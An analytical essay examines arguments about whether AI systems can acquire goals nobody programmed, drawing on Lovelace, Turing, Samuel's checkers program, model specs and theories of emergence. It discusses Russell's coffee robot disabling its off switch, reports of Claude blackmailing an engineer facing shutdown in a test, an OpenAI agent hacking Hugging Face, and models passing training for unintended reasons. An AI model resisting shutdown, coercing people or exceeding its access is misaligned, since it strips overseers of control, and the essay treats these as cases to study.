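# "Not explicitly programmed": what emergence can and cannot tell us about an AI system's goals

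## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems regularly do things that no programmer wrote into them. People have long disputed whether a system can also come to have goals that nobody wrote into it, and those on opposite sides appeal to the same fact, that the behaviour was "not explicitly programmed". A goal is explicitly programmed if the system's makers write it in as an instruction or an objective, but not if it merely follows from what they wrote or if the system learns it. Three arguments are often made from the fact that a behaviour was not explicitly programmed.

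The *inference from absence* is the argument that an AI system will not have a goal that nobody programmed into it. For example, someone might argue that a chatbot will not resist shutdown, since nobody wrote a wish to survive into it. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a well-known version in 2023. In the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he describes AI as mathematics and code that people build and control, and calls the idea that it will develop a mind of its own a superstition. Fortune (2023) carried a shorter version, that AI has no goals "because it's not alive". Only the argument about people building the code is an inference from absence, because the argument that AI is not alive, if sound, would apply however the code came about.

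The *inference from emergence* moves from the claim that unplanned behaviour can arise to the claim that a particular goal will arise, or probably will. One example is the argument that because language models picked up skills nobody planned, a more capable model will pick up a drive for power. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune (2026) that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives or resist shutdown. His claim that this can happen is only the premise of the inference. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, went further in an appearance covered in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), where he spoke of the technology as having a goal to "get more control". Moving from the weaker claim to the stronger one requires a further reason, and much of the dispute is about whether there is one.

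The *inference from walling off* is the argument that a system's goals cannot change because engineers have sealed its value function off from the rest of the system. "Value function" here means the component that scores outcomes. Suppose a household robot keeps its scoring rule in memory that its learning and reasoning cannot overwrite. On this view, the robot will pursue the same things for as long as it runs. The nearest real proposal comes from Yann LeCun, the third of the pioneers. In a post reproduced in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun proposes to fix the design of AI systems so that they can act only in pursuit of goals that people have set, and only within certain guardrails. The Decoder gives some of the guardrails, such as a rule against running people over. LeCun's proposal therefore restricts what the system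 may do as well as protecting its goals, and he does not say in the post that walling off the scoring rule would be enough by itself.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The inference from absence is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never built it (History of Science Museum, *Imagining AI*, 2022). In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the machine, with her own long notes. In *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

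She was writing about mathematics, not goals, and her claim was about where the engine's output comes from. She did not claim that people would foresee all of it. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations of harmony in a form it could work on. She also noted that one could invent laws for a series arbitrarily and obtain numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. She even granted that the punched cards might contain wrong instructions, though the mechanism itself never errs.

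Later readers read the remark as a limit on what machines can do. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Douglas Hartree, a British computing pioneer, wrote to the *Times* in November 1946 that the new machines could only do "precisely what they are instructed to do", and in 1949 he added Lovelace's words in support. Alan Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. In his first reply, he restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did his calculations in a hurry, assumed for instance that a voltage would be the same in two places, and was often wrong. In a footnote towards the end of the paper, he also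 pointed out that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only".

However, surprise is different from origination. Whether an output is surprising depends on what someone expected, not on where the output came from. A pocket calculator will surprise anyone who has misremembered the product of 17 and 24, even though it hasn't originated anything. Turing expected his critic to answer that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine, and he set that answer aside as a return to arguments about consciousness.

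In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix calls Turing's translation of origination into surprise "peculiar". Her example is "move 37" of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. None of the experts had anticipated the move's value, and it made them rethink the game, so the surprise was far from trivial. Yet it was one of the many moves that the rules allow, so Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, calls it "generative" but not original. For her, originality requires the ability to interpret a set of shared expectations and challenge them while staying intelligible. That standard may be right for art or law, but it is too demanding for the present dispute, because a system could pursue a goal that nobody gave it without being original in this sense.

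Turing's standard for origination, surprise, is so low that a calculator can meet it. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a more exact standard, the "Lovelace Test". An artificial agent passes if it produces an output by a process it can repeat, which rules out a hardware fluke, and if neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it produced that output. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass, since a designer able to build the agent could also explain the output, given enough time.

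Turing (1951) gave a better answer in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, and that anything else would be a mechanical fault. But people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. This seriously weakens the inference from absence, because a machine that follows its orders may still do things that the people giving them did not have in mind. Turing was "inclined to say" that a machine had originated something if its program led to an interesting result that nobody had anticipated. One may prefer to credit the programmer, but the machine's behaviour will be the same either way. Turing showed that makers cannot rule out a behaviour merely because they did not foresee it. He gave no reason to expect any particular behaviour,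 still less any particular goal.

### Programs and trained networks

The 1950 paper contains a second reply, about machines that learn, which bears more directly on present systems. Turing proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly with signals of reward and punishment. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In an ordinary computation, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment.

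In a hand-written program, people write the rules that produce the behaviour. A heating controller may consist of one line: if the room is below 19 degrees, turn on the boiler. The rule serves an objective, a warm room, that exists in the programmer's head and not in the code. A traditional chess program, by contrast, contains a scoring rule, say nine points for a queen and five for a rook, and searches for moves that lead to high-scoring positions. The objective, or a rough stand-in for it, is part of the running program, and a reader can point to it in the code.

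A neural network is a large formula that turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, its parameters; a modern language model has billions. People write the form of the formula. They also choose the training data and write a training procedure, which includes a measure of error, L. Nobody writes the values of the parameters. The procedure sets them, by repeating a small correction very many times:

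θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the step. Each round moves the parameters slightly towards less error. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that people later rate the model's outputs, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to give good outputs a higher score and bad ones a lower score.

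So a trained network does have an explicitly programmed objective, but that objective is in the training code. Once training ends, engineers can run the network without that code, using only the formula and its parameters. We cannot learn from the training code whether anything inside those parameters amounts to an objective, or whether it is the same objective. Turing noticed a related puzzle about how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed and that learning changes only lesser rules. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel.

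Much of the talk about programming fails to distinguish the two layers. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it was in love with him, and by Roose's account the company could not explain why. Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, replies that the chatbot was "merely doing what it was programmed to do", which was to produce likely sequences of words, and that its training data was full of romance novels. This is a plausible account of where the words came from, but it is weak reassurance. If "programmed" covers whatever a network produces when it runs as built, then a threat would have been programmed too, and the word no longer excludes anything. The inference from absence requires a narrower sense of "programmed", in which there are things that nobody programmed.

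### A robot that fetches coffee

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made famous, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee.

The robot's *policy* turns what it observes into actions. For example, the policy might make the robot push the handle if the door is shut and walk back slowly if the cup is full. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one. In training, the robot receives a *reward*, a number used as feedback. A sensor in the desk might send a 1 whenever it registers the weight of a full cup, and a 0 otherwise. The training procedure then makes the actions that came before a 1 more likely. Often the reward arrives only after hundreds of actions, and the procedure has to determine which of them contributed to it. LeCun and Manyika describe how this works in games such as chess and Go, where the result comes only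 at the end. The system estimates how promising each position is, then uses the final result to correct estimates that were too high or too low. In reinforcement learning, the field of training by reward, this estimate of future reward is also called a "value function", but it is different from the scoring component in the inference from walling off.

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent tries to make that number as large as possible. For the coffee robot, it could be U = 1 if there is coffee on the desk by nine o'clock and U = 0 otherwise. A robot built around such a rule also needs a model of the world that predicts what each action would lead to. It then picks the action a with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a. Reward differs from a utility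 function because it is a signal the robot receives from outside, not a rule it uses to choose actions. A robot trained by reward may contain no utility function, only a policy that tends to get coffee onto the desk.

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, in this case the coffee. An *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with another goal, such as reaching the kitchen or opening the door. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell argues that staying switched on is also an instrumental goal. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it can disable the switch without losing any utility, its expected utility is 0.95. A robot that maximises U will therefore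 disable the switch, even though U contains nothing about switches. Russell says this trait follows from the robot's purpose and the fact that a dead machine cannot achieve it, rather than being put in by humans or present from the start.

The robot's calculation requires that disabling the switch be among its options and that its model connect being off with the coffee not arriving. The Alignment Forum entry on Russell's slogan, "You can't get the coffee if you're dead", states the second condition explicitly and adds that the conclusion holds only "by default", when nobody has taken other measures. An essay published by Human Progress challenges the argument on these grounds. It points out that no chess engine resists being unplugged just before it delivers mate, and that designers can make goals apply only while the system is running and always subject to further instructions. The chess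 engine is a fair but limited example, because its only options are legal chess moves. Even so, the coffee robot is enough to refute the inference from absence as a general rule, because it has a goal that nobody programmed, which follows from one that somebody did. It also provides the kind of further reason that the inference from emergence needs, but only for this one goal and under these conditions.

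### What the dispute turns on

The dispute depends largely on what counts as *programmed*. Edesess uses the word for anything a network does as a result of its design. By that definition, the robot's interest in its off switch was programmed too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel were already arguing over this in 1960.

*Emergent* is no clearer, and neither of its two meanings helps predict which behaviours to expect. It can mean that a behaviour follows from the rules and the starting state but can, in general, be found only by running the system. It can also mean that the behaviour does not follow from the parts and their rules even in principle. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells under a few fixed rules, is the standard small example for distinguishing the two.

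People also disagree about what counts as a *goal*. Crawford (2023) calls a system goal-seeking if it can take actions towards a target state of the world, so a thermostat qualifies, but ChatGPT as it was in 2023 did not. The Human Progress essay uses a stricter definition, in which a goal must persist from one context to the next, so even a chess program has one only in a loose sense. How people interpret experiments depends on which definition they use. In a test scenario, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Fortune's report of Bengio's views treats this as an early form of self-preserving behaviour, while the Human Progress essay says Claude was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail.

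Protecting a value function from modification does not protect the rest of the system. If the coffee robot's rule U were stored in memory that nothing could overwrite, its policy, its model of the world, and the sensors that report whether there is coffee on the desk could still change. If the robot came to classify cold tea as coffee, it would deliver cold tea even though U had not changed. Researchers have also used formal models of self-modifying agents to study whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would choose to change its value function. In reinforcement learning, "value function" refers to an estimate that is corrected through learning, so making it unmodifiable would prevent that learning.

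## What "explicitly programmed" means

In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in *Science* about whether a machine can produce anything that people did not put into it. Samuel had written a program at IBM that learned to play checkers, and both men accepted that such a program could learn to beat its programmer. They disagreed about whether the programmer had put the winning play into the program. The answer depends on what "put in" means, and it can mean at least four things.

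### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a view he attributed to the man in the street. On this view, nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it, so people will always be able to interfere with its operation. Wiener thought people were using the first claim, about where behaviour comes from, to dismiss worries about control.

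Wiener began with game-playing machines. The simplest rate each move by fixed weights on factors such as mobility and the pieces gained or lost. A learning machine also reviews past games to find the weighting that best fits the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he wrote, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. Their list of factors might be rigid, but their tactics could be quite unforeseen, and even the weighting showed originality. He concluded that the machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but because the machine works faster than they do, they may understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. We had therefore better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

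This conclusion assumes that people supply the machine's purpose, as does Wiener's example of a machine trained on war games to conduct a nuclear war. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival, but it has no purpose of its own. Wiener goes beyond this assumption only when he compares intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates a duller Roman master. The comparison is weak because the slave had purposes before he had a master, and Wiener does not explain where a machine would get them.

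Samuel replied on 16 September. In the passages that Today in Science History reprints in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will or works by magic, and says that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, as specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. He adds that the machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

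The last step relies on a false choice. Wiener had described a machine that always follows its rules, with no magic involved, and still plays in ways its maker did not foresee. Samuel could accept this if "put in" covers consequences the programmer never worked out. If it covers only what the programmer wrote down, Samuel's own program is a counterexample.

### How the checkers program learned

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), put the learning time even lower than Wiener did, at 8 or 10 hours of machine time. His program could not follow a game to its end, so it looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

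S = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Each f measures some other feature of the position, such as how the pieces are spread around a diagonal of the board. Each w is a weight whose size determines how much the feature matters and whose sign determines whether it counts for or against the position. The program chose its next move by working backwards from the scores, on the assumption that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent would choose the one with the lowest.

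In the version that Wiener's description fits best, the program adjusted the weights as it played. After each move, it compared the formula's score for the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. Suppose the formula had rated a position at +4, and one move later the look-ahead gave +10. The first rating was probably too low, so the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. The program kept a record of how well each feature's contribution matched the direction of such errors and set the weights from these records. If a feature's record turned negative, the program reversed the sign of its weight. It also swapped features with poor records for others from a reserve list of 22.

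The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. In one series of tests, it became clear after 13 or 14 games that many of the weights had started with the wrong sign.

The learning procedure could not change P. Samuel explained that if someone reversed the sign of P, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He therefore called the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". In a footnote, he gave another reason for fixing P. The procedure looked for a formula whose earlier scores agreed with its later ones. A formula that merely counted the squares on the board would always pass this test, because the number of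 squares never changes, but it would be useless for choosing moves. Forcing the program to include P ruled out such a formula.

Samuel was right that this program's objective was his, and Wiener was right that its strategy was new to Samuel. Samuel supplied the objective, the list of features and the procedure for adjusting the weights. He could not have supplied the final weights, because he did not know how much each feature mattered or, in many cases, whether it was good or bad. But the program could only choose among the features he had listed. He wanted it to invent its own but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Samuel's later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

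### Four senses of "programmed"

Some of the program's behaviour was "programmed" in the sense that it was *written as an instruction*. For example, Samuel put the value of a king into the code as a ratio of three to two. A program can also have preferences that nobody programmed in this sense, so the absence of a preference from the code doesn't show that the program will lack it. By the end of its training, Samuel's program favoured some features that its starting weights had penalised, and nobody had written those preferences down.

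Behaviour can also be *entailed by what was written*, meaning that it follows from the code, the starting state and the inputs, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Samuel's example is an endgame with two kings against one, which the stronger side can nearly always win. Suppose a program has stored all these positions as wins. When it looks ahead, every move leads to a position marked as a win, so the scores don't favour the move that wins soonest. The program may keep moving without ever finishing the game, even though nobody wrote an instruction to delay. Several of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because the program lacked what he called a sense of direction. He solved the problem by shrinking a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it.

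If "programmed" means "entailed", the inference from absence holds. Unless it malfunctions, a computer does only what follows from its code, its starting state and its inputs, so a system will not have a goal that does not follow from these. But we would have to know everything that follows from them before we could apply this rule. Samuel wrote his program himself, and he still had to discover some of its consequences by watching it fail.

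Behaviour can also be *favoured by an objective that was written*. Samuel did not tell the program how to play the middle of the game, but it became good at this because good middle-game play helped it gain pieces and win. It is often reasonable to guess that a program will not acquire a preference that no written objective favours, but Samuel's program produced two results that its objective did not favour. First, he found that bad play by an opponent frequently led the program to credit the wrong features. When the opponent blundered, the program's position suddenly improved, and the procedure credited whatever features had counted in favour of the earlier position, even if they had nothing to do with the improvement. Second, features that had just come off the reserve list tended to gain large weights on very little evidence.

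The remaining sense is *learned from data that was supplied*. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the program also replayed annotated games from *Lee's Guide to Checkers* and adjusted its criteria to choose the experts' moves as often as possible. Samuel did not have to write those moves into the code as rules. Whether a program can acquire a way of playing that is absent from its data depends on how it learns. Samuel built one version that learned by rote, storing about 53,000 positions with their scores. It came to imitate masters in the opening, where the same positions recur, but its middle game hardly improved, and he estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to do much better there. A program like this is roughly limited to the ways of playing in its data. The version with adjustable weights could score any position, including those that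 had never come up in its games, so its preferences extended well beyond its data.

So the absence of a goal from the written code, which people can easily check, does not show that the system will lack that goal. The inference does hold if "programmed" means entailed by the code, but then nobody can check the premise for a complicated system. I suspect that much of the inference's appeal comes from switching between these two senses. Someone looks for a goal in the written instructions, does not find it, and concludes that the system will not have it, as though they had examined everything the instructions entail.

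Halpern comes close to doing this in *No Ghost in the Machine*, a more recent defence of Lovelace's view. He calls the fear of robots "getting away from us" baseless, because a computer only does what people know how to order it to do. Yet he also grants that, with enough layers of processing, it may become impossible to foresee what a robot will do, and that its action may horrify the programmer. He answers that the program will still have caused the action, and that the programmer or the commander will be responsible, never the robot. He may well be right about blame, but that gives us no reason to expect that the horrifying action won't happen.

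### What Samuel conceded

Samuel allowed for "subsidiary intentions", which concedes that a machine can have intentions nobody wrote into it. The idea probably comes from his 1959 paper, where he describes the less important features in the scoring formula as intermediate goals that show the program is heading in the right direction. If "programmed" means written as an instruction, this concession defeats the inference from absence. Samuel also sets no limit on which subsidiary intentions a machine might derive, so a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee has one in his sense.

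Samuel still held that derived intentions must come from somewhere. If he is right, a checkers program will not develop a goal about the weather unless that goal somehow follows from what people gave it. This counts against the view that complexity alone gives a machine new goals, but we cannot tell from it which goals will follow from a given objective.

His wording also obscures the difference between what a programmer intends and what a programmer specifies. If Samuel had typed a minus sign in place of a plus, the program would have played to lose its pieces. That behavior would have followed from what he specified, but it would not have been his intention or derived from it. Wiener was warning about this difference when he wrote about the purpose put into the machine.

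Samuel partly accepted that warning. Commenting on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and called this conclusion still valid. He also called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation almost paranoid, and in one draft he complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then their positions differed less on what machines can do than on how worried people should be and whom they should blame.

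Samuel's reply has a further problem when applied to present systems. In his program, P remained in the formula during play, so it still counted against any learned preference that led to losing pieces. A trained neural network need not contain anything like P, because its programmed objective is in the training code. Its parameters gave low error on the training examples, but that does not mean that the network aims for low error. When an opponent's blunder raised a weight in the checkers program, the program was following Samuel's rules, but the new weight did not serve his purpose. "Derived by rules that the programmer specified" therefore covers accidents of training as well as sensible means to the programmer's end.

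### Written guidance for current models

Besides training code, the makers of current models write long descriptions, in ordinary language, of how a model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

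These documents are as explicit as anything in Samuel's code, but the model does not execute them. If Samuel had changed the value of a king, his program would have used the new value in its next game. A sentence in a constitution affects a model much less directly, through training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Training on this material makes responses that fit the document more likely. Editing the document does not change the parameters of a model that has already finished training. Training on the new version may change the model's behaviour, but nobody can calculate from the edit exactly how.

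A company can also put instructions into the text that a model receives at the start of a conversation. These instructions are part of the model's input, and its parameters still determine whether it follows them, so a model can depart from its guidance without malfunctioning. Anthropic writes that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

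OpenAI is clear about the difference. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that its primary audience is people, not the model. It gives four reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec:

- Training may lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present.
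- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- Training cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

The last reason matters most here, because it means a model can pass every test in training without learning what its makers meant to teach it.

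The guidance is written down, but not in the program that runs. It reaches the model through training that favours some responses over others and through examples in the data, so we cannot determine a model's goals by reading the document. For instance, OpenAI states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. This shows what OpenAI is aiming for, but we would have to examine a given model to find out whether it has such a goal.

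In the updated Spec, OpenAI also asks for behaviour that nobody has written down. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not fully anticipate. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI is therefore trying to train models to go beyond their instructions in some ways and not in others. A developer who wants this cannot assume that a model won't do something just because nobody told it to.

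### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI, describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts the parameters much better than they understand what it produces. They also argue that AI systems grown this way will end up wanting things their makers did not intend.

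The phrase is accurate about the parameters but less accurate about the rest of the work. "Grown" can understate how much engineers decide, including what data to train on and which responses training should favour.

It also conflates the claim that nobody wrote the parameters with the claim that nobody understands them, though the first can be true without the second. The weights in Samuel's program were grown in the relevant sense, since they came from play. But each weight belonged to a feature that he had defined, and the program frequently printed out the 12 leading features with the records behind their weights. He could see that the weights were unstable, work out some of the reasons and correct the procedure. A modern network is opaque because it is vastly larger and its weights don't belong to features that someone defined, not simply because it learned. Better tools for examining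 networks could therefore reduce the opacity without anyone going back to writing AI systems by hand.

There is also evidence that developers' written intentions have more than a little influence on what training produces. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec with short scenarios and found that compliance had risen over time. It attributes a small part of the rise to judging older models by more recent policies, and the rest to real, broad improvement.

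However, I don't think rising compliance refutes Yudkowsky and Soares. Behavioural tests cannot easily distinguish a model that has learned the intended value from one that complies for some other reason, and OpenAI itself says the difference may show up only in new situations. Serious failures have also continued. CNA noted in its report on the October update, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that an OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Rising compliance shows that training can bring behaviour closer to a written description in the situations people test, but it doesn't show what the model would do in other situations.

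"Grown, not crafted" is therefore a good reply to the claim that an AI system cannot have a goal because nobody wrote it into the code. It is a much weaker argument for expecting any particular goal, such as power or survival, without evidence about what training favours and how learning generalises. Samuel's program was grown in part, and it mostly learned a better way to win at checkers, along with some mistaken preferences from its opponents' blunders.

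## What "emergent" means

Arthur Samuel had to run his checkers program to find out which features it would come to favour. People often call preferences like these, which nobody wrote down, "emergent". Philosophers use the word in a weak and a strong sense, and language model researchers use it for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau defines the weak sense in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system S made of small parts, and a rule D that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property P of S is weakly emergent if and only if P "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". If the system is deterministic and nothing enters it from outside, the only external condition is its starting state. Simulating the system means applying D step by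 step and seeing what happens.

Bedau's simplest example comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are. The R pentomino is a pattern of five living cells that spreads irregularly and scatters debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. The end of its growth is therefore weakly emergent.

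In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps. After 1,000 steps there will be 2,001² = 4,004,001 living cells. Because such results can be calculated without running the system, nothing that happens in Spreading Life is weakly emergent.

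For Bedau, weak emergence depends on whether a shortcut exists, even if nobody has found it. If a mathematician discovered a formula for the R pentomino's growth, we would learn that the end of its growth had never been weakly emergent. If there is no shortcut, even a being that calculated vastly faster than we do would have to go through the steps. Bedau says he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and he relies on empirical evidence instead.

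In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". His chapter *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), which *Two concepts of emergence* (2020) quotes, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Many philosophers reject this argument. Bedau defines strong emergence slightly differently, by causal powers that do not come from the parts. He finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in science.

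Chalmers defines weak emergence differently, requiring only that a phenomenon be unexpected given the low-level principles. From here on, "weak emergence" has Bedau's meaning.

### Why programs are at most weakly emergent

A deterministic program has a starting state s₀ and a rule f that gives the next state from the current state and whatever input x arrives:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

Anyone who has the starting state, the rule and the inputs can work out s₁, then s₂, and so on up to any step. The program's behavior at that step follows from its state, so the behavior is deducible in principle and cannot be strongly emergent. If it can also be deduced without working through every step, it is not even weakly emergent. Chalmers reasons in the same way about gliders, small patterns that travel across the Life grid. They may be unexpected, but they follow from the rules and the starting state.

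The argument also applies to programs that use random numbers, because Bedau counts each chance event as an external condition. In neural network training, for instance, the random initial parameters are part of the starting state and the training data is part of the input. The argument does not cover whether a running program would feel anything. If Chalmers is right, any feelings it had would be strongly emergent, but its outputs would still follow from its code and inputs.

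So an emergent behaviour always comes from the program and its inputs. A weakly emergent behaviour is still "programmed" in the sense that what was written entails it. It is therefore wrong to say that a machine has escaped its programming because a new behaviour emerged, or that nothing can emerge from a machine because it only follows its programming.

Emergent structure may come far more from a system's inputs than from its rules. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in which complex structure comes from simple parts interacting in simple ways, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system extracts much of its structure from a complex environment. The Game of Life is close to pure knowledge-out. A language model is a knowledge-in system because it learns from an enormous body of human writing. A behaviour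 that nobody planned may still come from that writing.

### Surprise, chance, faults and jumps

Weak emergence does not depend on surprise, although people often treat a behaviour as emergent because it surprised them. Someone who has watched the R pentomino many times will expect it to settle at step 1,103, but this behaviour is still weakly emergent. Bedau deliberately leaves aside accounts based on an observer's surprise. Chalmers is more sympathetic to them, and in a note he wrote as a student in 1990 he called emergence "a psychological property". On that view, a behaviour could stop being emergent once people got used to it, even if the system had not changed.

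Emergence doesn't require chance either. The Game of Life has no random element, and the R pentomino develops the same way every time. If a program reads a number from a source of electrical noise, nobody can predict the number, but it is an input and did not emerge from the program.

A weakly emergent property is not a malfunction, because it follows from the system's rules and a malfunction is a departure from them. If a faulty memory chip flips a cell while the R pentomino is running, what happens next no longer follows from the rule and the starting pattern. A programming mistake is not a malfunction in this sense, because the machine carries out the mistaken code exactly as written. So when an AI system does something its makers did not want, they can't assume that anything has broken.

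Finally, emergence need not be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of fluids, which physicists can describe with a few bulk properties, such as pressure, without tracking each molecule. That description doesn't require an abrupt change. They also point out that sudden improvement can occur without emergence, as when a program fails until someone adds its final control loop and then works at once.

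### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling something emergent does not explain it. A phenomenon is usually called emergent if it arises from the interaction of many smaller elements, which is true of everything above the level of individual quarks. He says that people who learn that intelligence is emergent "can make no new predictions", because the word describes no internal mechanism. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as when chemistry is said to emerge from interactions between atoms as described by quantum electrodynamics.

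*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word by saying that emergent wholes have properties that their parts lack. Bedau calls this nominal emergence and illustrates it with a circle, which has a shape although none of its points does. Yudkowsky complained that such a loose definition covers nearly everything, which is a good objection, since it covers even circles.

Bedau's definition of weak emergence is less vulnerable, because it excludes everything that happens in Spreading Life. It also makes a checkable claim about how to find out whether a system has a property. If the end of the R pentomino's growth is weakly emergent, no calculation can reveal it without going through the steps, and a formula that predicted it without them would refute the claim. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, argues that a similar criterion is objective, because whether a simulation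 can be compressed does not depend on our cognitive abilities. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the opposing view, that weak emergence is only a fact about what we can know. Developers can largely ignore this disagreement, since on either view they have to run the system to find out what it does.

Yudkowsky is still right about much of the word's use in arguments about AI. Knowing that a behavior is weakly emergent helps us choose a way to find out what a system will do, but it doesn't let us predict the result. If someone says that a drive for power is an emergent property of advanced AI, we learn at most that we would have to run such systems to see whether they develop one.

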